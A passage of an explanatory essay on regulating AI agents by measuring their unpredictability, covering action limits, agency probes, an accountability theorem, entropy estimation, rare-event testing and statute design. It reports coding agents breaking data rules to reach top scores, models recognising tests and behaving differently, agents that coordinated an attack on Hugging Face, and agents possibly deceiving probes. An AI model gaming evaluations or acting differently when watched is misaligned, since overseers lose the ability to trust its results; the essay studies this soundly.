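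A more modest case for the limit does not need the inductive step. Regular pauses give a person a chance to notice a problem, and they restrict how much an agent can do between pauses. This works only if the person looks at the whole task and not just the latest piece. If each approval restarted the count, an agent with a limit of ten could carry out a plan of 1,000 actions in 100 approved pieces, each of which might look harmless.

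### The limit and the tasks agents now complete

The best-known measure of how long a task an agent can handle uses human working time rather than a count of actions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the task length, in human time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Even the larger task set that METR (2026) introduced that January had only 31 tasks out of 228 that take a person eight hours or more. Evidence about the safety of long runs is probably at least as scarce, because these tasks test whether agents succeed rather than whether they stay safe.

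These times can't be converted directly into a number of actions. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, for instance by writing a whole program in one step. If better agents need fewer actions for the same task, the fixed limit in Osogami's rule lets each new generation do more, and the safety record of older agents is weaker evidence about newer ones.

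Usage data give a rough idea of how much a limit would restrict everyday use. Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, found that only about one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than 42 minutes and most were much shorter, according to the website Ftrain. METR's leading estimate at the time was nearly five hours. An agent that acted every ten seconds would take about 250 actions in 42 minutes. If a regulator set the limit at ten actions and raised it by one after each month without trouble, the limit would take 20 years to reach 250.

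Osogami says the rule would slow agents down by design. A regulator could soften it by initially setting the limit at run lengths that are already common, or by counting only the most consequential actions. According to the newsletter Latent Space, the same Anthropic study found that only 0.8% of agents' tool uses appeared irreversible, or about two in a run of 250. Requiring approval for those would interrupt users far less than a pause every ten actions, provided that someone could reliably identify them in advance.

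### Ceilings on agency

Boddy and Joseph would measure the agent's disposition instead of its actions. They hope to reduce the risks that led other researchers to propose "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world without acting in it, while keeping some of the benefits of agents. They divide agency into three dimensions:

- *Preference rigidity* is how consistently an agent keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding from one task to the next.
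- *Independent operation* is how far it proceeds on its own assumptions instead of asking for clarification.
- *Goal persistence* is how far it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail.

Suppose a hotel's website rejects the booking agent's payment. A persistent agent tries another card or another hotel, while a less persistent one reports the failure. An independent agent decides for itself whether the user would accept a hotel further from the centre. An agent with rigid preferences favours the same hotel chain whatever the user's instructions.

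The measurement would come from the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can train a *linear probe*, a simple formula that adds up these numbers with different weights, to detect whether some property is present. Earlier work by Chen and colleagues used probes to find and alter a chatbot's internal picture of its user's age, gender, education and social status. Boddy and Joseph would adapt the method to agency:

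1. Researchers give the model many tasks with several steps that involve more or less of one dimension, such as persistence.
2. They train a "reader" probe to score that dimension, and a "control" probe to find the direction in which the model's internal numbers change with it.
3. An operator sets a target between −1 and 1, as with a slider.
4. While the agent works, the system shifts the internal numbers along that direction until the reader's score reaches the target.

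Regulators could then require tests before release, like crash tests for cars, and set different limits for different uses. An agent in critical infrastructure might have low rigidity and independence but high persistence, while a research assistant could have more independence. Insurers could charge more for agents with high scores. Regulators would prohibit further development or use of agents that score above a hard ceiling, to prevent harm to society as a whole.

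Boddy and Joseph had not built the sliders. They hypothesise that probes can measure and control agency, and they give no number for any ceiling. They expect an agent to find it harder to deceive a probe than to deceive someone who reads its answers. This is plausible, but lowering the probe's score to the target does not prove that the behaviour has changed. A probe trained on examples of persistence might respond to words that often accompany it, such as "retry". Researchers would have to compare the scores with what agents do in tasks unlike those used for training.

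The unit of measurement is another difficulty, because its size can differ between models. A shift of 1 moves the reader's score by one standard deviation, the typical amount the score varies across a fixed set of tests. If one model's score varies four times as much as another's, the same shift moves that score four times as far. Boddy and Joseph expect the settings to have a stable meaning across models, but a legal ceiling would need evidence of that.

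A limit on agency would also be a poor substitute for a limit on unpredictability. Rigid preferences make an agent easier to predict, and persistence often makes its results easier to predict but its methods harder. The score would not reflect any control outside the model. For example, the booking agent's probes could give the same reading whether or not its software requires the user to confirm each payment.

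### A threshold for accountability

*The Accountability Horizon* derives its threshold from a theorem about responsibility. It gives each AI agent four scores, which run from 0 to 1:

| Component | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Epistemic autonomy | The share of the uncertainty in the agent's beliefs that knowing its supervisor's beliefs would not remove |
| Executive autonomy | How often it acts outside the set of actions its supervisor would approve |
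| Evaluative autonomy | How far its ranking of outcomes differs from its supervisor's |
| Social autonomy | The share of its messages that it sends on its own initiative |

The theorem uses only epistemic and executive autonomy, and multiplies the two. An agent that acts outside its approved set 30% of the time and has an epistemic autonomy of 0.85 scores 0.30 × 0.85, or about 0.26.

The theorem applies to systems that contain a *mixed loop*, a chain of influence that includes both people and AI agents and returns to its starting point. In the paper's hospital example, a diagnostic program informs a treatment program, which advises a physician, who sends new information back to the diagnostic program. Each member of the system gets a share of the responsibility for each type of outcome, and the shares have to satisfy four axioms:

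1. **Attributability:** Only those whose actions affect an outcome can bear responsibility for it.
2. **Foreseeability Bound:** Nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome, given what they did and knew.
3. **Non-Vacuity:** At least one member bears more than a negligible share.
4. **Completeness:** The shares add up to 1.

Let n be the number of members in the smallest mixed loop, and let Λ be the lowest product of executive and epistemic autonomy among the AI agents in such loops. The proof then runs as follows:

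1. Some outcomes depend only on how the members of the loop respond to each other. Attributability gives everybody else a share of zero.
2. Each member's forecast has to take account of an AI agent that acts partly on beliefs the others cannot see. The paper argues that nobody's forecast of the outcome can therefore have a probability above 1 − Λ.
3. By the Foreseeability Bound, each share is at most 1 − Λ, so all n shares together are at most n × (1 − Λ).
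4. Completeness requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible if n × (1 − Λ) is less than 1.

The threshold, or "accountability horizon", is therefore:

Λ* = 1 − 1/n

It is 0.5 for a loop of two members, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. The paper works out some invented examples with loops of three:

| System | Λ | Most responsibility the loop can bear |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.175 | 2.475 |
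| Trading firm | 0.621 | 1.137 |
| Trading firm with more autonomous agents | 0.700 | 0.900 |

In the last case, nobody can bear the remaining 10% of the responsibility. If people review the AI's output but send nothing back, the system has no loop, so the theorem does not apply to it at any level of autonomy. The paper also reports calculations on 3,000 simulated systems, all of which behaved as the theorem predicts. These simulations check only that the mathematics is consistent, and nobody has yet estimated the scores for a real system.

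The threshold would have some strange effects as a regulatory trigger. It rises with the size of the loop, so a company could use agents with more autonomy by routing decisions through more people, although long chains usually make responsibility harder to trace. Because Λ is the *lowest* score in the loop, adding one program with little autonomy could bring a system of very autonomous agents below the threshold. High epistemic autonomy can also be useful, since a diagnostic program that only repeated the physician's diagnosis would be worthless as a second opinion.

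Measurement errors could decide borderline cases. If each score may be wrong by 0.05, the paper recommends treating a system as over the threshold once Λ exceeds 0.667 − 0.1, or 0.567. The original trading firm would then also exceed the threshold.

### Which axiom to give up

Dropping Non-Vacuity would change nothing, because the proof does not use it. Relaxing Completeness would help a little. If the shares had to add up to only 0.9, the threshold for a loop of three would rise from about 0.67 to 0.7. Nobody would then be responsible for some of the harm, but a compensation fund could still pay the victims.

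The way the paper applies attributability is more questionable. The proof leaves out everyone outside the loop, including the company that built the agents or connected them. On an ordinary view of causation, a company that builds a trading agent helps cause the agent's losses. Leaving out such companies has an odd result in the hospital example. The physician can bear at most 82.5% of the responsibility, so at least 17.5% has to fall on the two programs, which can't pay damages.

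The Foreseeability Bound is the first axiom a critic should drop. Suppose the speeding driver's chance of hitting a child on one trip past the school is 1 in 10,000. If the driver does hit a child, the axiom limits the driver's share of responsibility to 0.01%. The other 99.99% would have to go to people who were even less able to predict the accident. The axioms therefore conflict in an ordinary road accident, with no AI or loop involved. The example also undermines the paper's claim that a fair assignment always exists below the threshold, because the proof of that claim assumes that everyone's probabilities add up to at least 1.

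The paper bases the axiom partly on a doctrine that makes liability proportional to the probability that the defendant caused the harm. A court estimates that probability after the harm has happened, so it differs from the probability beforehand that the harm would occur. For the driver, the court's estimate may be close to 100%. Negligence law requires only the general type of harm to be foreseeable, and can then make the driver pay for all of it.

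The paper considers giving up the Foreseeability Bound while keeping highly autonomous agents, but its example is a human overseer who takes responsibility for an outcome they had no influence on, which would make the overseer a scapegoat. Strict liability for the company that deployed the agents would be easier to defend, since its decision to deploy them contributed to the harm.

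## Estimating unpredictability in practice

The formulas for unpredictability require the probabilities of an agent's actions. A tester has to estimate these by running the agent many times and recording what it does. The result depends on who makes the forecasts, how finely the tester records the agent's behaviour, how many runs there are and which situations they cover.

### The forecaster's share of the error

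Let p(x) be the true probability of an outcome x, and q(x) the probability that an observer gives it. A common way to score the observer is to charge log₂(1/q(x)) bits when x happens. An observer who gave the outcome 50% loses 1 bit, and one who gave it 1% loses 6.6 bits. Over many runs, the average is:

average error = Σ p(x) log₂(1/q(x)) = H(X) + Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x))

The first term on the right is the entropy, the lowest average error possible for anyone with the same information. The second is the extra average error caused by inaccuracies in the observer's model. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the observer has every probability right.

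Suppose again that the booking agent buys 9 times in 10 when the fare is below the user's limit. Three observers who can see such a fare would score as follows:

| Observer's forecast of a purchase | Average error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |
| 99% | 0.68 bits | 0.21 bits |

A tester who measures forecasting errors therefore gets an upper limit on the agent's entropy but cannot tell how much of it is penalty. The figure falls when the forecaster improves, even if the agent stays the same. If a regulator replaced the language model it used as its standard forecaster with a better one, most agents would appear more predictable.

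People's sense of which tasks are hard can be a poor guide to where a model will fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models on short puzzles and picture questions. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Across 19 types of question, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so a tester who expected models to struggle where people do would have been wrong more often than right. The researchers wrote the questions to make models fail, which may exaggerate the mismatch.

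Ignoring an agent's memory can also add a large penalty. Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Synchronizing to the Environment*, worked out its size for an observer who sees a stream of symbols but not the mechanism that produces it. They use three quantities:

- H(L) is the entropy of L observations in a row.
- The *entropy rate* h is the uncertainty about the next observation for someone who has seen a very long past.
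- The *excess entropy* E is how much information the past gives about the future.

Suppose the observer estimates the uncertainty per step by dividing H(L) by L. If L is long enough to cover the system's memory, the estimate is too high by:

H(L)/L − h = E/L

The device that alternates between on and off is a simple case. Its first state determines all the others, so H(L) is 1 bit however long the record is, h is zero and E is 1 bit. An observer who estimates h by dividing H(L) by L mistakes the structure for randomness, so the estimate is too high. It is 1 bit per step when each step is treated separately, 0.1 bits with blocks of ten steps and 0.01 bits with blocks of 100.

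Longer blocks reduce the error but require far more data. With 20 possible actions there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five, and the system may change before the observer has seen enough of them. The booking agent might also remember events from months earlier, and avoid a whole hotel chain in June because one of its hotels cancelled a booking in March. A tester who looked only at the last few web pages would mistake this for chance.

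Assuming too much memory causes the opposite error. Crutchfield and Feldman show that observers who wrongly believe they have captured all of a system's memory will underestimate its uncertainty, which is a kind of overfitting. A forecaster flexible enough to memorise 100 logged runs would estimate their uncertainty as zero. Testers can avoid this by scoring the forecaster only on runs it was not trained on.

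### Wordings, deletions and robots

Suppose an agent always books the same hotel but words its email in one of 1,000 equally likely ways. The entropy of its emails is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Another agent always sends the same email but deletes the user's archive once in 1,000 runs. The entropy of whether it deletes the archive is 0.001 × 9.97 + 0.999 × 0.0014, or about 0.011 bits. The harmless agent scores nearly 900 times as high as the dangerous one.

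This result comes from how much detail the tester records. If the tester records only whether the hotel received a booking, the first agent's entropy drops to zero. Merging outcomes can never raise entropy, so a less detailed record always gives an equal or lower score.

Real agents show the same effect. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how quickly agents operate a desktop computer, describes five runs in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cleaned up a column of film titles in a spreadsheet. The agent succeeded every time, using 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 batches of actions. In the slowest run it entered a formula separately for successive rows, while in the fastest it filled the whole column at once. These five runs give an estimated uncertainty of zero for the result and about 1.9 bits for the number of batches.

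The tester also has to choose a resolution for continuous quantities such as prices, angles and times. Recording a payment to the nearest cent instead of the nearest euro can increase the measured unpredictability by as much as log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

Martius and Olbrich (2015), in *Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots*, examined this problem in two simulated robots, a snake with eight segments and a six-legged machine. They estimated how much information a robot's past movements give about its future ones. This is a measure of structure, so a high value means more predictability, but it depends on resolution in a similar way. For a system without randomness:

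information ≈ constant − D × log₂(ε)

Here ε is the smallest difference the observer can detect, and D is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe the movement. Halving ε raises the value by D bits. For the crawling snake, D was about 1 at coarse resolutions and about 2.5 at fine ones, because the small movements were more complicated than the overall motion. Since the value depends on ε, the robot has no single correct value.

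The choice can even reverse a ranking. Martius and Olbrich analysed the six-legged robot's movements after two, four and eight minutes of learning to jump. One standard estimate, taken at the finest resolution, was highest after two minutes and lowest after eight. Their own measure, which removes the effect of scale, gave the opposite order when they applied it to the larger movements. They attribute the first result mainly to noise, which hid the fine structure and increased as the robot learned.

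Software agents mostly take discrete actions such as clicks and commands, so resolution matters less for them than for robots. But the tester still has to choose whether to record words, commands or results. Recording only harms makes estimation harder because serious harms are rare.

### Rare events and small samples

The simplest way to estimate entropy is to put the observed frequencies into Shannon's formula. This estimate is highest when every run has a different outcome, so with 100 runs it cannot exceed log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, however unpredictable the agent is. For the agent with 1,000 wordings, a tester would typically see about 95 different emails in 100 runs and estimate about 6.5 bits instead of 10.

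Observed frequencies thus tend to underestimate unpredictability, while a forecaster's errors on new runs tend to overestimate it. A tester could report both figures and treat the true value as probably lying between them. The range will be narrow for a thermostat and wide for an agent that writes emails.

Neither method helps much with the agent that deletes archives. In 100 runs there is a 90% chance that it deletes nothing, and the tester then estimates its entropy as zero. For an event like this it makes more sense to estimate the probability directly. If the agent does something harmful with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, then:

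chance of no harm in n runs = (1 − p)ⁿ

When n independent runs include no harmful outcome, statisticians usually set the 95% upper limit on the probability of harm per run at the value of p for which the chance of seeing no harm in n runs is 5%. For large n, that value is close to 3/n. So if 10,000 runs include no harmful outcome, the upper limit is about 3 in 10,000. At a million runs a day, a probability at that limit would mean about 300 harmful outcomes a day.

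The tester would need about 3 million clean runs to bring the limit down to one a day. GPT-6 Astra cost between $4.30 and $4.90 per task on one task set in *cua-speedrun*. At those prices, the runs would cost about $14 million, and a single harmful outcome would raise the limit again.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Agents that exchange messages, as OpenAI's did before they attacked Hugging Face, can all fail together. A thousand runs that depend on one shared message board may provide little more evidence than a single run.

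One alternative is to extrapolate. Each question to a language model has some probability of producing an unwanted answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that the highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of questions grows, so a developer can measure it in a small test and project it to a large release. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested, including for help with dangerous chemical synthesis and for attempts to gain power. This is a big improvement on waiting for failures, but it presumably works only if the test questions resemble those users will ask.

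Testers can also try to produce rare behaviour on purpose. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating realistic examples of a chosen behaviour, such as swearing or switching languages, with as few calls to the model as possible. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model by brute force until it has some real examples and then trains the model on them. These methods could show a regulator what a failure would look like, but they could not by themselves show how often it would occur.

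### Test situations and real ones

Every estimate is an average over the situations in the test. Suppose the booking agent is completely predictable when a hotel accepts its booking, and has 1 bit of uncertainty when the hotel cancels. Its conditional entropy is 0.02 bits if 2% of the test cases are cancellations, but the same agent's is 0.5 bits if half of them are.

Testing each kind of situation only once can miss failures, because similar situations can produce very different results. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into families of four that tested the same skill with different details. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of 18 models failed the same version of the question. The models got that version wrong in 72% of attempts and the other three in about 3%. A tester who left that version out would have concluded that the models could do the task. Rabanser and colleagues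 also found that agents coped well when tools broke down but often did worse when the researchers merely rephrased the instructions.

Settings also affect the result. At high reasoning effort, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash answered every question in a family correctly in all four attempts for 45% of the families. At minimal effort, it did so for only 8%. Connection speed may matter too. In *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra got the same score in all five runs on 48 of 50 tasks. In a repeat with much faster screenshots, which can arrive before an application has updated its window, this number fell to 45. The difference is small enough to be chance, but a tester may need to specify even details like screenshot speed to make a result repeatable.

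Real settings also change after a test. Websites change their layouts, prices move, and other companies' agents start competing for the same rooms. A tester can simulate some of this, but other agents are particularly hard to simulate because their behaviour may depend on the agent under test. Many agents also keep notes from one session to the next. If an agent has no notes when it is tested, its score may not apply after a month of use, so the tester would have to repeat the test from time to time.

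Most troublingly, an agent may behave differently because it recognises a test. Suppose an agent deletes the archive once in 1,000 ordinary runs but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 90% of tests. In 10,000 test runs it would delete the archive about once instead of ten times, and the tester would have a 37% chance of seeing no deletions. If it recognised every test, no number of test runs without a deletion could establish an upper limit on how often it deletes the archive in ordinary use.

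Since 2025, AI developers and outside testers have reported that leading models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some models write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. Recognising a test doesn't always make an agent behave better, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, but testers cannot assume that the effect of recognition will be so visible. Replaying tasks from real use should make tests harder to recognise, but the agent's actions in a replay must have no real consequences, and a capable agent might notice that.

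### How much agents vary between identical runs

Researchers have recently begun to repeat the same task many times under fixed conditions. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 60,000 runs. It tested 12 combinations of three open-weight models, two agent programs and two temperature settings, and each combination made ten passes through 500 software repair tasks. The share of tasks completed varied from pass to pass by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these early differences led to different solutions.

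The table shows how often two of the agents repaired a fault on one attempt, on at least one of five attempts and on all five. For comparison, the last row gives the figures for an imaginary agent with the same 34.4% chance on every task.

| Agent | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Imaginary agent | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |

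DeepSWE-preview is much more predictable than the imaginary agent, because it nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others. But for more than a third of the tasks, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, and even the best observer would remain unsure whether a given attempt at those tasks would succeed.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied a single task in more depth. They gave coding agents a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave late, and asked them to improve it. The score was the chance that the improved program would rank a late flight above a punctual one. They paired each of three agent programs with each of two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. Scores from the same pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst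 pairings' average scores. Someone who compared two pairings that used the same model, with three runs each, would have picked the worse one 28% to 44% of the time.

The rare runs are more interesting for regulation. In 10 of the 312 runs, the agent broke the rules about data by training on records reserved for evaluation or by using information from the whole batch of flights it had to score. These ten runs produced the seven highest scores, so a user who kept the highest-scoring run would have chosen one that broke the rules.

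The experiment also shows how little we can learn from 52 runs. One pairing broke the rules five times and two never did, but even for those two, the 95% upper limit on the rate of violations is about 5.6%.

Token use also varies between runs. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), ten runs with the same instructions and the same code used between 1.4 and 10.6 million input tokens. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, reports very different results from three runs of the same model on the same task. The variation was greatest in tasks that involved several applications, probably because each decision gives the runs another chance to diverge. If so, regulators would need the most repetitions for the long, complicated tasks that most need testing.

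### Forecasting which runs will fail

An agent that varies between runs could still be manageable if someone could predict its failures. Researchers usually judge such forecasts by AUROC, the chance that the forecaster rates a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect forecasts score 1.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a forecaster that predicts whether an agent will fail at a software task before the agent starts, using only the task's properties. It scores 0.841, which is within the range of systems that monitor the agent closely while it works. Much of those systems' apparent success may therefore come from recognising hard tasks rather than from noticing that a particular run is going wrong.

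*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tests two abilities separately in a small agent that carries out household tasks in a text-based simulation: telling easy tasks from hard ones, and telling good runs of the same task from bad ones. The agent's own confidence scored 0.884 on the first but only 0.651 on the second, and at the first step the second score was 0.529, hardly better than guessing. Counting the steps, on the assumption that long runs tend to fail, scored 0.750. The agent's model, Qwen2.5-7B, is small and old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems.

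However, researchers have found related problems in other agents. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested several measures of uncertainty during long research tasks and found them of limited use before the task ended. An agent that seems unsure halfway through may succeed by trying a new line of search, while one that seems confident may still fail. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately. They were also better at recognizing which customer service tasks they had failed, but not in open-ended work on the web, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

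On this evidence, a regulator could reasonably restrict an agent to tasks on which it seldom fails, since forecasters are best at predicting which types of task an agent will fail on. Relying on a monitor to stop individual runs before they go wrong looks much riskier. These experiments also concern failure to complete a task, so a monitor trained on such failures might not flag an agent that completes its task by breaking the rules.

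### Whether more capable models are more consistent

Rabanser and colleagues tested models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Accuracy rose steadily over this period, but reliability improved only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

Results for newer models are more favourable. Kelly and colleagues put each of their 544 questions to 18 recent models six times. The table shows the results for four of these models. The last column is the share of question families in which a model would answer all four versions correctly four times in a row.

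| Model | One attempt | At least one of four | All four | Whole family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The gap between the second and third columns of figures shows how much a model varies on the same question. It is 31 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, but only 0.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra gets few questions wrong, and it gets most of those wrong every time, so anyone who has seen it try them can easily predict its failures. Google's mid-sized Gemini 4 Neon is an exception to the pattern, since it did better on whole families than the company's flagship. The questions were short and required no tools, so these results may not carry over to agents.

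Some evidence suggests that they do. GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 50 computer tasks in *cua-speedrun* in all five runs, two tasks in four runs and six tasks in none. Its consistency score is about 0.97 out of 1 on the formula of Rabanser and colleagues. In *EvoWeb* (2026), where coding agents extend web applications through a series of ten requests, the grade of Anthropic's Fable 5 had a standard deviation of 0.004 over three repetitions, compared with about 0.025 for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Three repetitions are too few for a precise estimate.

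The best recent models seem to have become more consistent in whether they succeed, at least on short, well-defined tasks. The spreadsheet example suggests that their methods still vary, which matters if one of the methods is harmful.

There is little evidence on whether better models break rules less often. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka replaced one of their models with a larger one from the same family, the average score improved. But 12 of the larger model's 156 runs broke the data rules or produced a program that did not work, compared with 6 of 156 for the smaller model. The difference could easily be due to chance, and finding out would take several hundred more runs of each model.

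## Writing the measure into a rule

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful regulatory threshold as a compromise between what should attract scrutiny and what people can measure. A statute on unpredictability would have to specify what it regulates, who makes the forecasts, which outcomes count, how the test runs, what score is too high, who does the measuring and which changes require a new test.

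Most regulation leaves such things vague. Reed and colleagues examined UK and EU rules on online platforms, personal data, finance and AI, and found that they rest on three assumptions:

- Companies can assess and control the risks of what they do, including the risks of technology they buy.
- People make and carry out the decisions. The rules then need no precise standard of performance, because people can recognise competent work by other people.
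- Companies can give reasons for their decisions and explain what went wrong.

Autonomous agents upset all three, so a rule about them has to spell out more.

### A purchasing agent in two settings

Suppose a company sells an agent that buys supplies for small offices. It can order from a closed catalogue of approved sellers or shop on the open web. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, draw the same distinction for personal assistants, whose environment is simpler if they have to use dedicated channels than if they can roam the internet. A tester runs 300 purchases in each setting, with these invented results:

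| Outcome | Closed catalogue | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| The right order | 98% | 70% |
| No order, because the agent asks for help | 1% | 15% |
| A wrong order that the seller will take back | 1% | 10% |
| A loss that nobody can reverse, such as payment to a fake shop | 0% | 4% |
| Anything else | 0% | 1% |
| **Uncertainty about the outcome** | **0.16 bits** | **1.36 bits** |

If the legal limit is 1 bit, the agent passes in the catalogue and fails on the web. A statute written differently could reverse either result.

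The law could apply to the model, the product or each deployment. EU law already separates the first two. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the two providers have different duties. A model on its own has no score here, because it can't buy anything until somebody gives it tools and a setting. The product's score is an average across settings. If customers make 90% of their purchases from the catalogue and the rest on the web, the average is 0.9 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 1.36, or 0.28 bits, so the product passes despite failing on the web. Testing every office separately would give the most accurate answer but cost far too much. A compromise would be to test the product once in each type of setting and license it for the settings where it passes.

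The result also depends on the choice of observer. The 1.36 bits measure the uncertainty of someone who knows only that the agent is shopping on the web, as a bank might. A tester who reads the request first can predict the agent's behavior better. Suppose 60% of requests name an exact product, and the agent gets 99% of these right and asks for help with the rest. The other 40% describe a need, such as "something to keep the meeting room cool", and cause nearly all the problems. The tester's average uncertainty is then about 0.85 bits, which is low enough for the agent to pass when it shops on the web.

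The agent also passes if the tester records only whether a purchase ended in one of the last two outcomes in the table. Those outcomes occur in 5% of purchases, so the tester measures 0.29 bits. But recording more detail can make the agent fail, even in the catalogue. If the catalogue offers eight equally good brands of every product and the agent picks one at random, a tester who records the brand will measure about 3.1 bits.

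The statute would also need to specify the test's mix of requests, the number of repetitions, and whether the websites are live or simulated. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for organisations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends test environments that resemble real use as closely as possible, but warns against giving agents access to real tools too early. For example, a purchasing agent tested with a live payment card could lose someone's money.

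The limit of 1 bit is arbitrary. The agent would fail in both settings if the limit were 0.1 bits and pass in both if it were 1.5. Reed and colleagues suggest avoiding arbitrary numbers by requiring an AI system to perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act does this by comparing self-driving cars with careful and competent human drivers. A regulator could give the same 300 requests to experienced office buyers and use their results as the limit. This would work well for the rate of serious losses but badly for entropy, because good buyers may be hard to predict, and an agent that always chose the worst offer would score better than they did.

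No single company is well placed to do the measuring. Reed and colleagues explain that developers know their model's weaknesses and customers know how they will use it, but neither knows both. The EU mostly relies on companies' own assessments. The newsletter datalawgy reports in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that providers, supervised by national authorities, decide whether their own systems are high-risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the UK also rely on companies to report their own training compute, with no independent technical means of checking the figures.

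Self-measurement also gives companies a reason to monitor less. Reed and colleagues note that careful monitoring produces evidence that a regulator can use against the company, whereas a company that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance. A rule on unpredictability would therefore have to require logs, let an outside tester sample them, and treat missing logs as a failed test.

### When a passing score expires

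In a University of York blog post, *Up and down the Pyramid of Predictability*, Smith (2022) describes how an approved system can fall back below the threshold of acceptable safety. An accident may reveal a hidden fault or a false assumption. Someone may move the system to a new environment, or connect it to other systems that don't behave as its designers expected.

Smith's example is the infusion pump, which delivers fluids and drugs into a patient's bloodstream. As the pumps' software became more sophisticated, it took over tasks that had been manual or mechanical. From 2005 to 2009, the United States recorded 56,000 incidents involving the pumps, including injuries and deaths. The Food and Drug Administration responded by suggesting software validation and explicit safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough.

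The purchasing agent could fall below the threshold in the same ways. It might pay a fake shop. A customer might switch on web access, or connect the agent to accounting software that pays every order automatically, so nobody sees a wrong order before payment.

A statute could list the changes that call for a new test. IMDA's list includes model updates, new tools, new business settings, unusual behaviour and changes in the law. It suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refining a prompt, and a full one for a new model or more autonomy. The lighter review may be too generous, since Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often did worse when the researchers only rephrased the agents' instructions.

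The EU AI Act uses a general definition instead. Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. This definition is awkward to apply to agents whose behaviour shifts with experience. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Providers may also benefit from making vague forecasts. A provider that had written "the agent may start buying from new kinds of seller" could argue that it had foreseen almost anything. The Commission plans guidelines on the subject, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

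A third option is statistical. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes running an agent repeatedly to establish its normal range of variation, then treating behaviour outside that range as drift. If 500 catalogue purchases a month normally produce about five requests for help, 15 in a month would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 months, and could trigger a new test. Each month should be compared with the range at approval, because if the company recalculated the range every month, a slow drift might never leave it.

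### Lowering the score without lowering the danger

The easiest way to game the measure is to fix the random seed. A test that only repeats the same requests then measures zero bits, but the agent may still pay fake shops in 4% of web purchases, and the office still cannot tell which ones. Fixing the seed could even increase the danger, because if every copy of the agent responds in the same way, one fake shop could deceive every office that makes a certain request. Random variation would have spared most of them.

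The remedy is to test how well an observer can forecast the agent's response to *new* requests, while slightly varying the wording, prices and search results. IMDA also recommends varying repeated tests slightly.

A developer could also choose easy test settings. If the web test contained only requests that name an exact product, the score would fall from 1.36 bits to 0.08. To prevent this, the regulator could draw test requests at random from logs of real use and keep them secret until the test. For a new product without logs, the regulator could base the setting on the company's advertising. According to datalawgy, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems similarly treat a system presented as broadly applicable as intended for high-risk uses, even if a line in the terms of service excludes them.

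If a developer claims that the agent uses only the catalogue, the software around the model should enforce that limit. IMDA prefers such controls to written instructions, which a model might not follow.

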